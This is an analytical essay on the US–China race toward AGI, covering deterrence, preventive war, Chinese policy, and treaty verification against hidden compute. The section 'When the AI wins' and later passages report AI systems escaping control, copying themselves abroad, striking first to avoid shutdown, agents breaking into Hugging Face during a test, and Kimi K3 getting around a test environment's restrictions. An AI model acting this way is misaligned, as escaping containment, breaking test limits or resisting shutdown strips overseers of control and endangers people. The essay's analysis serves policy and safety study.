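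If AGI is only moderately powerful, its nuclear weapons still protect China, and if AGI is nearly all-powerful, an American monopoly is frightening too. Proponents of racing therefore need a system strong enough to defeat China's deterrent but not strong enough to free its owner from every restraint at home. Such a system may be possible, but they have to argue for it. Rendall and colleagues are less sure than Fearon that anyone can work out the limits of AGI's power. They suggest that people wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a reason to be less confident of Fearon's conclusion, but it isn't evidence that a disarming strike would work.

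Nuclear weapons also protect only what a state would risk nuclear war to keep. If China lost the race, it might keep its government and territory but lose markets, allies and influence, and end up secure but isolated, like North Korea. That would be a serious defeat, but well short of the permanent domination that advocates of racing describe.

### How big would the lead have to be?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI development as a series of capability levels. Proponents of racing often seem to assume that at some level AI gives its owner dominance over everyone below, including a rival one level behind. But dominance might depend on the size of the gap. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

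There are several reasons to doubt that anyone could open such a gap. If each improvement costs more than the last, a follower can advance for less money than the leader. A follower can also train its model on the leader's answers (distillation) or steal the leader's model. In 2025, observers generally rated the leading companies' security at level two or three out of five, and only level five stops the most capable states from stealing what they most want.

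To dominate, the winner would also have to turn its lead in AI into a lead in weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to build them all by itself. Fearon adds that even a brilliant design requires factories and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) argues that a country that lost the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it were more resilient.

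The best argument on the other side is the intelligence explosion, which is why Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months could be decisive. Suppose dominance takes a gap of 15 levels, the leader is six months ahead, and each country gains one level a month. The gap is six levels, which isn't enough. If AI then takes over the leader's research and makes it five times faster, the leader gains 30 levels in the six months before its rival reaches the same point.

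The gap stops growing once the rival's research speeds up too, and it shrinks if progress later slows. So the leader would need to use its advantage quickly. If it needed two years to build new factories and produce weapons in them, then by the time the leader finished, its rival would have had self-improving AI for 18 months. A cyberattack wouldn't require new factories, and Fearon concedes that a country that could disable its enemy's military networks while protecting its own might gain a great deal in the short run.

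Stealing a model would narrow the gap but might not close it. Brundage expects America's rivals to stay close behind, limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running AI systems. A country that stole a model but had a tenth as many chips could run far fewer copies, so its research would still be slower.

A decisive advantage is therefore possible, but only if research speeds up sharply, the gap lasts, and the leading country has a quick way to use its lead and keeps control of its systems throughout. A government that raced because it was sure of gaining this advantage would be assuming that all four conditions would hold. But Chinese leaders might have good reason to fear a decisive American advantage even if they thought it unlikely.

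### How a race could lead to war

Karl Mueller of RAND argues that peace depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders believe about it. For a disarming nuclear strike, the possibilities look like this:

| | The rival doesn't fear a strike | The rival fears a strike |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI makes one possible** | The leader might disarm the rival before it can react | The rival may attack first or hurriedly disperse its weapons |
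| **AGI doesn't make one possible** | Nuclear deterrence works much as before | The rival may start a war over a danger that doesn't exist |

Even if Fearon is right about the technology, he hasn't ruled out the last of these. He considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles would make such fears worse. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, nuclear powers that thought they might lose their weapons would keep them readier to launch and take ambiguous warnings more seriously.

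Leaders would also have less time to decide. Brundage describes a "flash war" in which automated forces respond to one another faster than leaders can follow, let alone use a hotline. The name comes from the 2010 flash crash, when automated trading helped send American share prices plunging within minutes. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker nuclear state might hand launch decisions to AI for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating the decision.

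AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war any time soon. Mueller argues that wars don't start by accident and thinks the historical evidence for this is strong. But people made the decisions in past wars, so that history is a poor guide to what automated forces would do.

AI could also make it harder to know who is stronger. For example, a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already crippled its forces. Rendall and colleagues worry that two states could go to war because each expected to win. Fearon draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that both sides should be more reluctant to attack if neither can be sure its systems are free of enemy hackers. Who is right may depend on whether leaders recognise their own uncertainty, since a general will hesitate only if he suspects that the enemy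 has hacked his missiles.

A state might also attack deliberately to stop a rival from getting ahead. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) write that the pressure on leaders to do this depends on how large and sudden a shift in power they expect, whether an attack would prevent it, how much they would lose by attacking, and whether they think a conflict with the rival is coming anyway. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that the absolute likelihood of war is low in all of them, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

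That second finding counts against the expectation that an American victory would bring peace. The state with the monopoly would know that AGI was real, while the state behind it might still think AGI was science fiction. If the United States won, it might be tempted to bomb or sabotage Chinese laboratories before they caught up. Gwern had described this as one of the choices an American government with a year's lead would have, and Chinese leaders can foresee it too.

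Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

In his newsletter, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (*Import AI 430*, 2025) concludes from the RAND research that leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may be more willing to attack to stop a rival from getting it. Rendall and colleagues note that leaders who dismiss superintelligence are likely to underestimate the danger of losing control of it, so keeping leaders ignorant would not solve the problem.

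Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid exaggerating the military power AGI would bring. He admits that governments have little influence over such claims, because companies make big promises to attract investors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a leading state could refrain from building systems that would let it easily overpower its rivals. Even if rivals didn't fully trust it, a little more confidence in their own safety could be enough to keep them from starting a war.

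These fears could lead to war over Taiwan sooner than over AGI itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Beijing claims the island. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that American technology controls could drive a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Fearon adds that better targeting with AI could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on the island. Nuclear deterrence makes the conquest of a great power very unlikely, but two nuclear powers could still fight over territory that matters more to one of them, and that fight could turn nuclear.

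### When the AI wins

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues brought these dangers together in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A country that races might be overtaken, it might set off a war, and everyone might lose control of AI. Scholars of arms races have long known the first two dangers. Britain could build battleships and still lose its lead to Germany, or frighten Germany into a war, but there was no risk that the battleships would act on their own.

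Fearon says in his essay that he has no considered view on whether AI systems could themselves become a threat to security. His argument about deterrence depends on governments fearing the destruction of their cities. A misaligned AI might not care about that, and it could copy itself to computers in other countries, so there might be nothing to retaliate against. Even if Fearon is right that AGI would not let America conquer China, he could have missed the worst outcome.

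International relations theorists call a world without a common government anarchy. A state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy with a hierarchy, with itself at the top. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escaped control might take that place instead. The country that built it would then be no better off than the country it had beaten in the race.

They also extend the security dilemma to people and machines. People might fear that an AI was about to gain power over them, and the AI might expect them to shut it down. Each could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would prefer to cooperate. This remains speculative, but some current systems already break rules to get what their training rewards. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models,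 during a test.

If a Chinese superintelligence could escape human control and endanger Americans, the United States has a reason to want Chinese alignment research to succeed. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, each side gains when the other's weapons fail. There is a partial precedent in the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to alignment in the same way, even without a wider agreement.

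Sharing alignment research could make a rival's AI more useful for domination, a drawback that sharing nuclear locks mostly avoided because a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Suppose there is a 30% chance that China builds superintelligence first, and a 50% chance that it would then lose control. The risk to the United States from a runaway Chinese system is 15%. If sharing research cut the chance of losing control to 20%, that risk would fall to 6%, but the risk of China dominating the world with obedient AI would rise from 15% to 24%. Sharing is worthwhile only if the American government thinks a runaway Chinese system would be worse than Chinese domination, and doesn't expect its research to speed China up much.

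Many other developers could cause the same disaster. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. They warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. Coming first would protect the United States from that developer only if the American AI were under control and able to stop others. Using it to stop others could look to Beijing like the start of an attack.

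## 2025 and 2026: the evidence on whether China is racing

The case for racing assumes that a rival is already trying to reach AGI first, or soon will be. A government can want good AI without racing to AGI. If it were racing, it would probably make AGI an explicit goal, pool its scarce chips in one or two projects, as the Manhattan Project pooled uranium and physicists, and spend on a similar scale. It would also keep its best methods secret and stop its leading researchers from going abroad.

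Some of these signs are weaker evidence than others. Governments announce goals they never pursue, and they guard researchers for ordinary commercial reasons. Pooled computing power would be the best evidence, because it is expensive and hard to hide, and a country that mainly wanted AI in its factories would have little use for it.

### Beijing's plans

In August 2025 China's State Council published its AI+ initiative, the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. According to Transformer, it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the Internet+ plan of 2015, it aims to spread a technology across industries, and its most urgent purposes are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems.

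In its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China says it will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which Transformer takes as a sign that Beijing hasn't committed itself to any particular approach. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had called for attention to general AI in April 2023. That China still planned only to explore it three years later suggests it wasn't the government's most urgent project, since governments usually describe those in stronger terms.

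The Chinese term is also ambiguous. *Tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", could mean a machine that equals people at all mental work or just a system that is useful in many industries. A translator who writes "AGI" has chosen the first meaning. The ambiguity doesn't show that Beijing has modest aims, though, because a Chinese official could use the term to mean what Sam Altman means by AGI.

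Other official writing points towards the modest meaning. In the *People's Daily*, China's economic planning agency compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which changed the world without giving any one country permanent dominance. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Party has long asked how AI can serve its economic, political and social goals in the next five years.

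### What Chinese companies want

Company leaders are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was the company's goal, and that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger obstacle than money. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate aim.

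Some have since begun to discuss the intelligence explosion. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". These remarks matter more than general talk of AGI, because a decisive strategic advantage probably depends on self-improvement. jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu is at least one exception.

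In China, as in the United States, a company's ambition to build AGI doesn't mean the government is racing to build it. But the Chinese government can direct its companies more easily than the US government can, so it could quickly adopt their goal if it wanted to.

Chinese researchers also disagree about how to reach AGI. Most of Silicon Valley expects to reach it by training language models with ever more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, is sceptical of that approach. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Analysts usually cite China's interest in robots as evidence that it isn't pursuing AGI. If Beijing agreed with Zhu and Yao, some of its work on robots could be part of a slower attempt to reach AGI.

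### Money and chips

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on data centres and computing | $1 trillion or more in 2027, by estimates that Kyle Chan cited on the Brookings podcast | Alibaba alone: 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, announced in February 2025 |
| Investment in one developer | $13 billion in OpenAI from Microsoft alone, according to Transformer | About $2 billion raised by Zhipu, including its stock market listing |

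The figures in each row aren't exactly comparable, but that doesn't explain a gap this large. If five Chinese companies each spent as much as Alibaba promised, together they would spend about $90 billion a year, less than a tenth of the American estimate. The gap in chips is similar. David Feith estimated that Huawei would produce at most 2.5% as much computing power in 2026 as American chip designers. That probably overstates the gap, because it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies import, smuggle or rent abroad.

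Public money doesn't close the gap either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for the AI industry over five years. That averages about $28 billion a year, and it covers far more than AGI research.

China might be spending little because it can't race, rather than because it doesn't want to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the whole explanation, China might start racing as soon as it has enough chips.

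Two of Beijing's choices suggest otherwise. First, Transformer reported in 2026 that the government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power. A country short of chips but determined to reach AGI first would have the strongest reason to pool them. If six laboratories have 50,000 chips each, none can train a model that needs 200,000, but a national project that combined their chips could.

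The second piece of evidence is Beijing's decision to limit imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would have bought as many as Washington would sell. Beijing chose to protect its own chip makers, which may give China better chips in several years but leaves its laboratories with fewer in the meantime. That choice is hard to reconcile with a belief that AGI is both near and decisive, and fits better with preparing for a long contest.

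### Secrecy and travel

Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy or technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Most leading Chinese developers publish models that anyone, including American competitors, can download and study. But openness also helps Chinese companies win customers, and Beijing could end the practice if it came to see the models as strategic weapons.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a 2025 Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that Washington might detain them to use as bargaining chips. A state racing to build AGI would discourage such travel, but so might any state in a bitter trade dispute.

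### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who warned in 2018 about the language of an AI race, makes the fullest argument that China isn't racing. His paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction", first circulated in 2025, compares race rhetoric with what is known of Chinese policy and behaviour. It concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote this conclusion, agree that China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, at least in public.

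*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* similarly says, "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." It says the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them based in the United States.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's method works well for tracing who spread the story but less well for showing that the story is false. The paper also predates the latest Chinese talk of self-improving models.

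Several China specialists reach much the same view. On the Brookings podcast, Chan described China as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it takes AI very seriously but mainly wants to use it everywhere, from drug discovery to government services. Graham Webster of Stanford told Transformer that he doesn't see an "epic, messianic narrative" about AGI in most Chinese discussion. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that in 2021 and 2022, a general worry in the United States about the misuse of AI became a worry that China might use AGI to gain "unspecified advantages". Washington, he argues, then built its policy around that fear.

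Their agreement is some evidence, since they study Chinese policy professionally. But it is weaker evidence than several independent findings would be, because they rely on much of the same public material.

R. David Edelman, a former White House official who spoke on the same Brookings podcast, partly disagrees. He accepts that the word "race" oversimplifies, and he thinks Americans often use it to justify policies they already wanted. But he believes China's political and economic imperative does revolve around a race, and that the idea is "more baked into the dynamic" there. He also said that American laboratories are pursuing AGI, while the Chinese government and its laboratories are pursuing applications. His view is therefore compatible with Chan's, because China could be racing hard for economic strength and technological independence without racing for AGI.

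### Soldiers, secrets and followers

China's armed forces want AI. They write of "intelligentised" warfare, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology. Americans have good reason to watch such projects, which could matter in a war over Taiwan. But a self-driving supply vehicle doesn't need AGI, and the United States has similar programmes. According to Lawfare, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins", and said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Sun Lei, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations, urged governments in September 2026 to be cautious about military AI to avoid an arms race. These statements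 don't show what either country's armed forces are doing.

China could also be running a secret project, and public documents can't rule that out. They can make it less likely. Suppose an analyst starts with a 30% suspicion that Beijing is secretly racing. If it were, the public record might still look as it does with a probability of 40%, because the government would be trying to hide the project. If it weren't, the record would look this way with a probability of 90%. After reading the record, the analyst should lower the suspicion to

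(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 16%.

With these invented numbers, the evidence halves the probability that China is racing to about one in six, which is still too high for an intelligence agency to ignore. Searching for unexplained data centres and missing chip shipments would do more to settle the question than reading more Five-Year Plans.

The best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that a country that follows closely can threaten the leader's position whatever its goals are, even if China is hiding nothing. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 without a national AGI programme. If AGI gives decisive power to whoever has it, China could gain that power too by copying each American advance within months, and might decide only then what to do with it.

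How far China would catch up during an American pause depends on how much its laboratories rely on American work. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and pauses for six. If Chinese laboratories would advance just as fast without American models to learn from, the lead falls to three months. If half of their progress comes from copying American ideas and training on American models' answers, they slow down too, and the lead falls only to six months. Heavy dependence is also an argument against the United States speeding up, because Chinese laboratories would speed up with it and both countries would reach dangerous systems sooner.

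### How far behind is China?

In 2026 Dario Amodei put the American lead at 6 to 12 months. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that the estimate depends on whom you ask: "Three months, six months, 18 months."

The usual measure of the gap is how long a Chinese model takes to match a score that an American model reached first. The research group Epoch AI used a scale that combines many tests, and reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. This estimate is probably a better guide than any single release, but it is nearly a year old, and the field changes every few weeks.

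The method has several weaknesses. Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests, which makes a follower look closer than it is. The scores also cover only models that outsiders can use. If American companies keep a new model to themselves for three months and Chinese companies release theirs after one, a gap of seven months between public releases means a real gap of nine. Even when a Chinese laboratory matches an American model, it has fewer chips and so can run fewer copies.

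Chinese models are now capable enough to pose risks of their own, even though the laboratories building them are several months behind their American rivals. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. American models have done similar things.

Amodei had based the healthy-lead argument on a lead of two years. By his later estimate, the lead is short enough that a six-month safety delay would use up between half and all of it. That estimate is also hard to reconcile with what officials say. Trump says that America is ahead "by a lot", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is "trailing substantially". If they are right, there is time for caution, but if they are wrong, it is difficult to see how a sprint would produce the large lead that was supposed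 to make caution possible.

### What Chinese officials fear

Chinese regulators have planned for loss of control since at least 2024. A safety framework released that September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, a version published a year later added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence.

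China followed with rules for AI agents in May 2026. Under these rules, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". A foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. On November 3 the economic planning agency said that the country would speed up the legislation itself and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system.

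The strongest warning appeared on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), or "How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance", was published under the name Qing Yuan. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal's website repeated the passage on November 27 in a shorter article, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

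The warning takes up only one sentence of a long essay that also covers unequal access to AI, deepfakes and cultural differences. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress, and some may see the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Qing Yuan wants governments to leave industry room to experiment inside firm safety limits, and doesn't call for slower development. The essay blames certain countries' export controls for destroying the trust the great powers need to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessment. It proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. That might build trust, but would leave the most dangerous systems until last.

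*Superintelligence development* (2026), a commentary in the state-run *China Daily*, argued that it is better to "slow down a bit" than to risk an irreversible disaster. It also said that countries with advanced AI bear the greater responsibility for preventing reckless development. A country in second place can easily recommend a general slowdown, because the leader would lose more from it. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, the state newspaper *Global Times* dismissed his call as a "Cold War" tactic.

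A government that fears losing control of AI might still race. Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and their companies kept building more powerful models. But the Chinese warnings weaken the common American argument that Beijing would ignore the danger whatever Washington did. At least some influential people in China understand the danger, and regulators there have begun to write rules.

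### Could the prophecy fulfil itself?

If China isn't racing now, American talk of a race might persuade it to start. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the race story is dangerous partly for this reason, and Rendall and colleagues share the worry. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, raises it too. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the collection argues that the story is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

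American warnings about losing to China could plausibly push China to race. Vice President JD Vance has said that if America paused for safety, it might find itself "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Lawfare. A Chinese official who hears this could reasonably conclude that falling behind would be dangerous for China too.

There is some evidence that China is reacting to the United States. Chan thinks export controls have made Beijing keener to produce its own chips. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure, and called for much stronger AI security, according to The Straits Times. This looks like the beginning of a security dilemma. But Chen was responding to the models' capabilities, and Beijing to the export controls, so both might have reacted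 the same way even if Americans had never talked about a race. China had already set targets for making its own chips in 2015, seven years before the main controls.

The order of events also fits poorly with the idea that American race talk is a self-fulfilling prophecy. That talk grew much louder between 2024 and 2026. Over the same period, Beijing left AGI out of its main AI plan, limited imports of chips that its laboratories wanted, and wrote more openly about losing control of AI. Chinese companies did become more ambitious, but AI's growing abilities alone could explain that.

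It is unproven, and based on the public record probably false, that American rhetoric has already started a Chinese race to AGI. The claim that it could start one in future is much stronger, because Beijing already has capable laboratories, willing company leaders and a growing supply of its own chips. The clearest warning of such a race would be an order to those laboratories to pool their chips or stop publishing their models.

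## 2024 to 2026: agreements to slow down, and the problem of cheating

If Beijing hasn't started racing to AGI, the two governments could still agree not to race. By the end of 2024 they had agreed on very little. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru on November 16, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said in *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement before. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

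The statement doesn't define human control, so a president with 30 seconds to approve a strike recommended by AI would arguably satisfy it. Both leaders called for prudence in the military uses of AI, but they arranged no inspections, and neither promised to limit AI development. The agreement was easy to reach because neither side had to give up anything it was known to want.

### Proposals for a longer delay

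In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark co-founded, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for developing it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Support for a ban therefore seems to cross party lines, but the heads of the leading AI companies didn't sign, and the statement contained no explanation of how a ban would work.

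A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a draft treaty of 15 articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Any country could join, but the United States and China would run the system through a council that acts only when both agree. The researchers, who work at MIRI, estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the treaty has to cover everyone.

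The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is banned.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek trained V3 with about three times as much computing as the limit allows, and developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but couldn't substantially retrain them.

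Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The chips would go into sites open to inspectors, who would also track new chips from the factory. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

A violator could face sanctions or have to surrender hardware. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb its AI facilities, and the rest would promise not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to destroy or hand over its large clusters first.

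In July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, an American non-profit called the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is a story about how the two governments might do this. Its authors call it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, describes the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

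1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones.
2. They move the chips to data centres that each side can audit.
3. From the early 2030s, companies train better models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together.
4. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level of the most brilliant people. Huge numbers of these AIs, confined to guarded data centres, work on alignment.
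5. Around 2040, once people are very confident in the results, AI gets the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

The last step conflicts with what Biden and Xi affirmed. It is meant to stop a leader from launching missiles in a coup, but it would require more trust in AI than either government has shown.

The philosopher William MacAskill asks for much less in a proposal that the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026. The United States would promise to pause frontier development for one month once a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion was beginning. During that month it would host a convention to draft treaties on AI, new weapons and space resources. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. The United States would probably keep its lead after such a short pause, but a month leaves very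 little time to settle those questions, and an unusually fast intelligence explosion could be over before the delegates met.

| | 2025 statement | Draft treaty | Plan A | MacAskill's convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Development of superintelligence | Large training runs and research into better methods | Development above a rising ceiling | Frontier development in participating countries |
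| For how long | Until scientists and the public support it | Until it is safe, possibly decades | Superintelligence waits until about 2040 | One month, unless extended |
| Who decides | Not specified | The United States and China, by consensus | The United States and China | Mostly the United States |
| What deters cheating | Not specified | Inspections, sanctions and, finally, force | Audits that leave little computing power hidden | Only countries that pause can take part |

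In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains why the AI Futures Project thinks a deal is necessary. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He proposes that the United States pause research immediately and seek either Plan A or the draft treaty. If China insisted on racing, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

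### What inspectors could check

Governments already verify nuclear treaties partly by counting. As *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains, states declare their nuclear material, and international inspectors measure it to check that none has gone into weapons. This approach suits advanced chips fairly well because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, a single Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to monitor that too.

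*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that a country can use alone, such as satellites and spying, from those that need access for inspectors or special hardware. How much a country can find on its own depends on the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues think large data centres are easy to find and clusters of fewer than 100 chips quite hard. They also calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the treaty's limit. If larger clusters are equally efficient, the times look like this:

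| H100 chips | How hard they are to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Hard | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Uncertain | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 4 months |

A fairly small hidden cluster could therefore break the treaty within days. But the researchers set the limit low to leave a margin of safety, so a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would be weaker than the leading models of 2025. With 2025 methods, only a cluster big enough to be detected could complete a run a thousand times larger in a reasonable time.

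Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing. Training normally requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables would help to prevent training. Monitors could also record the data going in and out. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price. Tapping the heavier traffic inside it would be harder.

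*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to use these records without a chip that both sides trust. The operator commits to a set of records that it can't alter later. Inspectors then choose some at random and repeat the computations to see whether the results match. If they check a fraction *r* of the records and *N* are false, the chance of missing every false one is

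(1 − r)ᴺ.

If 5,000 records were false, checking one record in a thousand at random would catch at least one of them more than 99% of the time, so inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the work. They would still have to decide whether a computation that matched its record was allowed, and might learn commercial or military secrets while doing so. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this conflict between transparency and security among the main difficulties, along with proving that something isn't happening.

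The hardest thing to check is what finished models are used for. Scher and colleagues focused on training because AI in 2025 didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Now that laboratories rely heavily on AI agents, a treaty would also have to control what those agents work on, which would mean looking much more closely at private work.

People can reveal cheating that monitoring of computers misses. The draft treaty provides for interviews with AI researchers and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so intelligence agencies could keep track of many of them. But a handful of unknown researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new method without anyone noticing.

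### A hidden data centre

Suppose a Chinese ministry buys 10,000 H100s through a front company shortly before the treaty takes effect. The ministry reports the chips as scrapped but installs them in an old aluminium works, where they use about 14 megawatts of electricity. It wants to train a model with 10²⁷ operations, which will take three years.

Inspectors might first notice that nobody has certified the destruction of the chips. Satellites might pick up waste heat from a factory that sells no aluminium, spies might intercept messages, or an engineer might talk. Say that auditors have a 40% chance of catching the project in a year, satellites and spies 30% each, and whistleblowers 20%. The chance that all four miss it is then

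0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 24%.

If each year's result were independent of the others, the project would have about a 1% chance of staying hidden for three years. But a disguise that works in the first year may well work in the third, so the chance is somewhere between 1% and 24%. These numbers are invented. One weakness can also defeat several checks at once. For example, if a chip factory never recorded the chips, auditors would have nothing to look for.

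The evidence would be easier to interpret under the treaty than under deterrence by sabotage, because an undeclared cluster of 10,000 chips would violate the treaty whatever the chips were used for.

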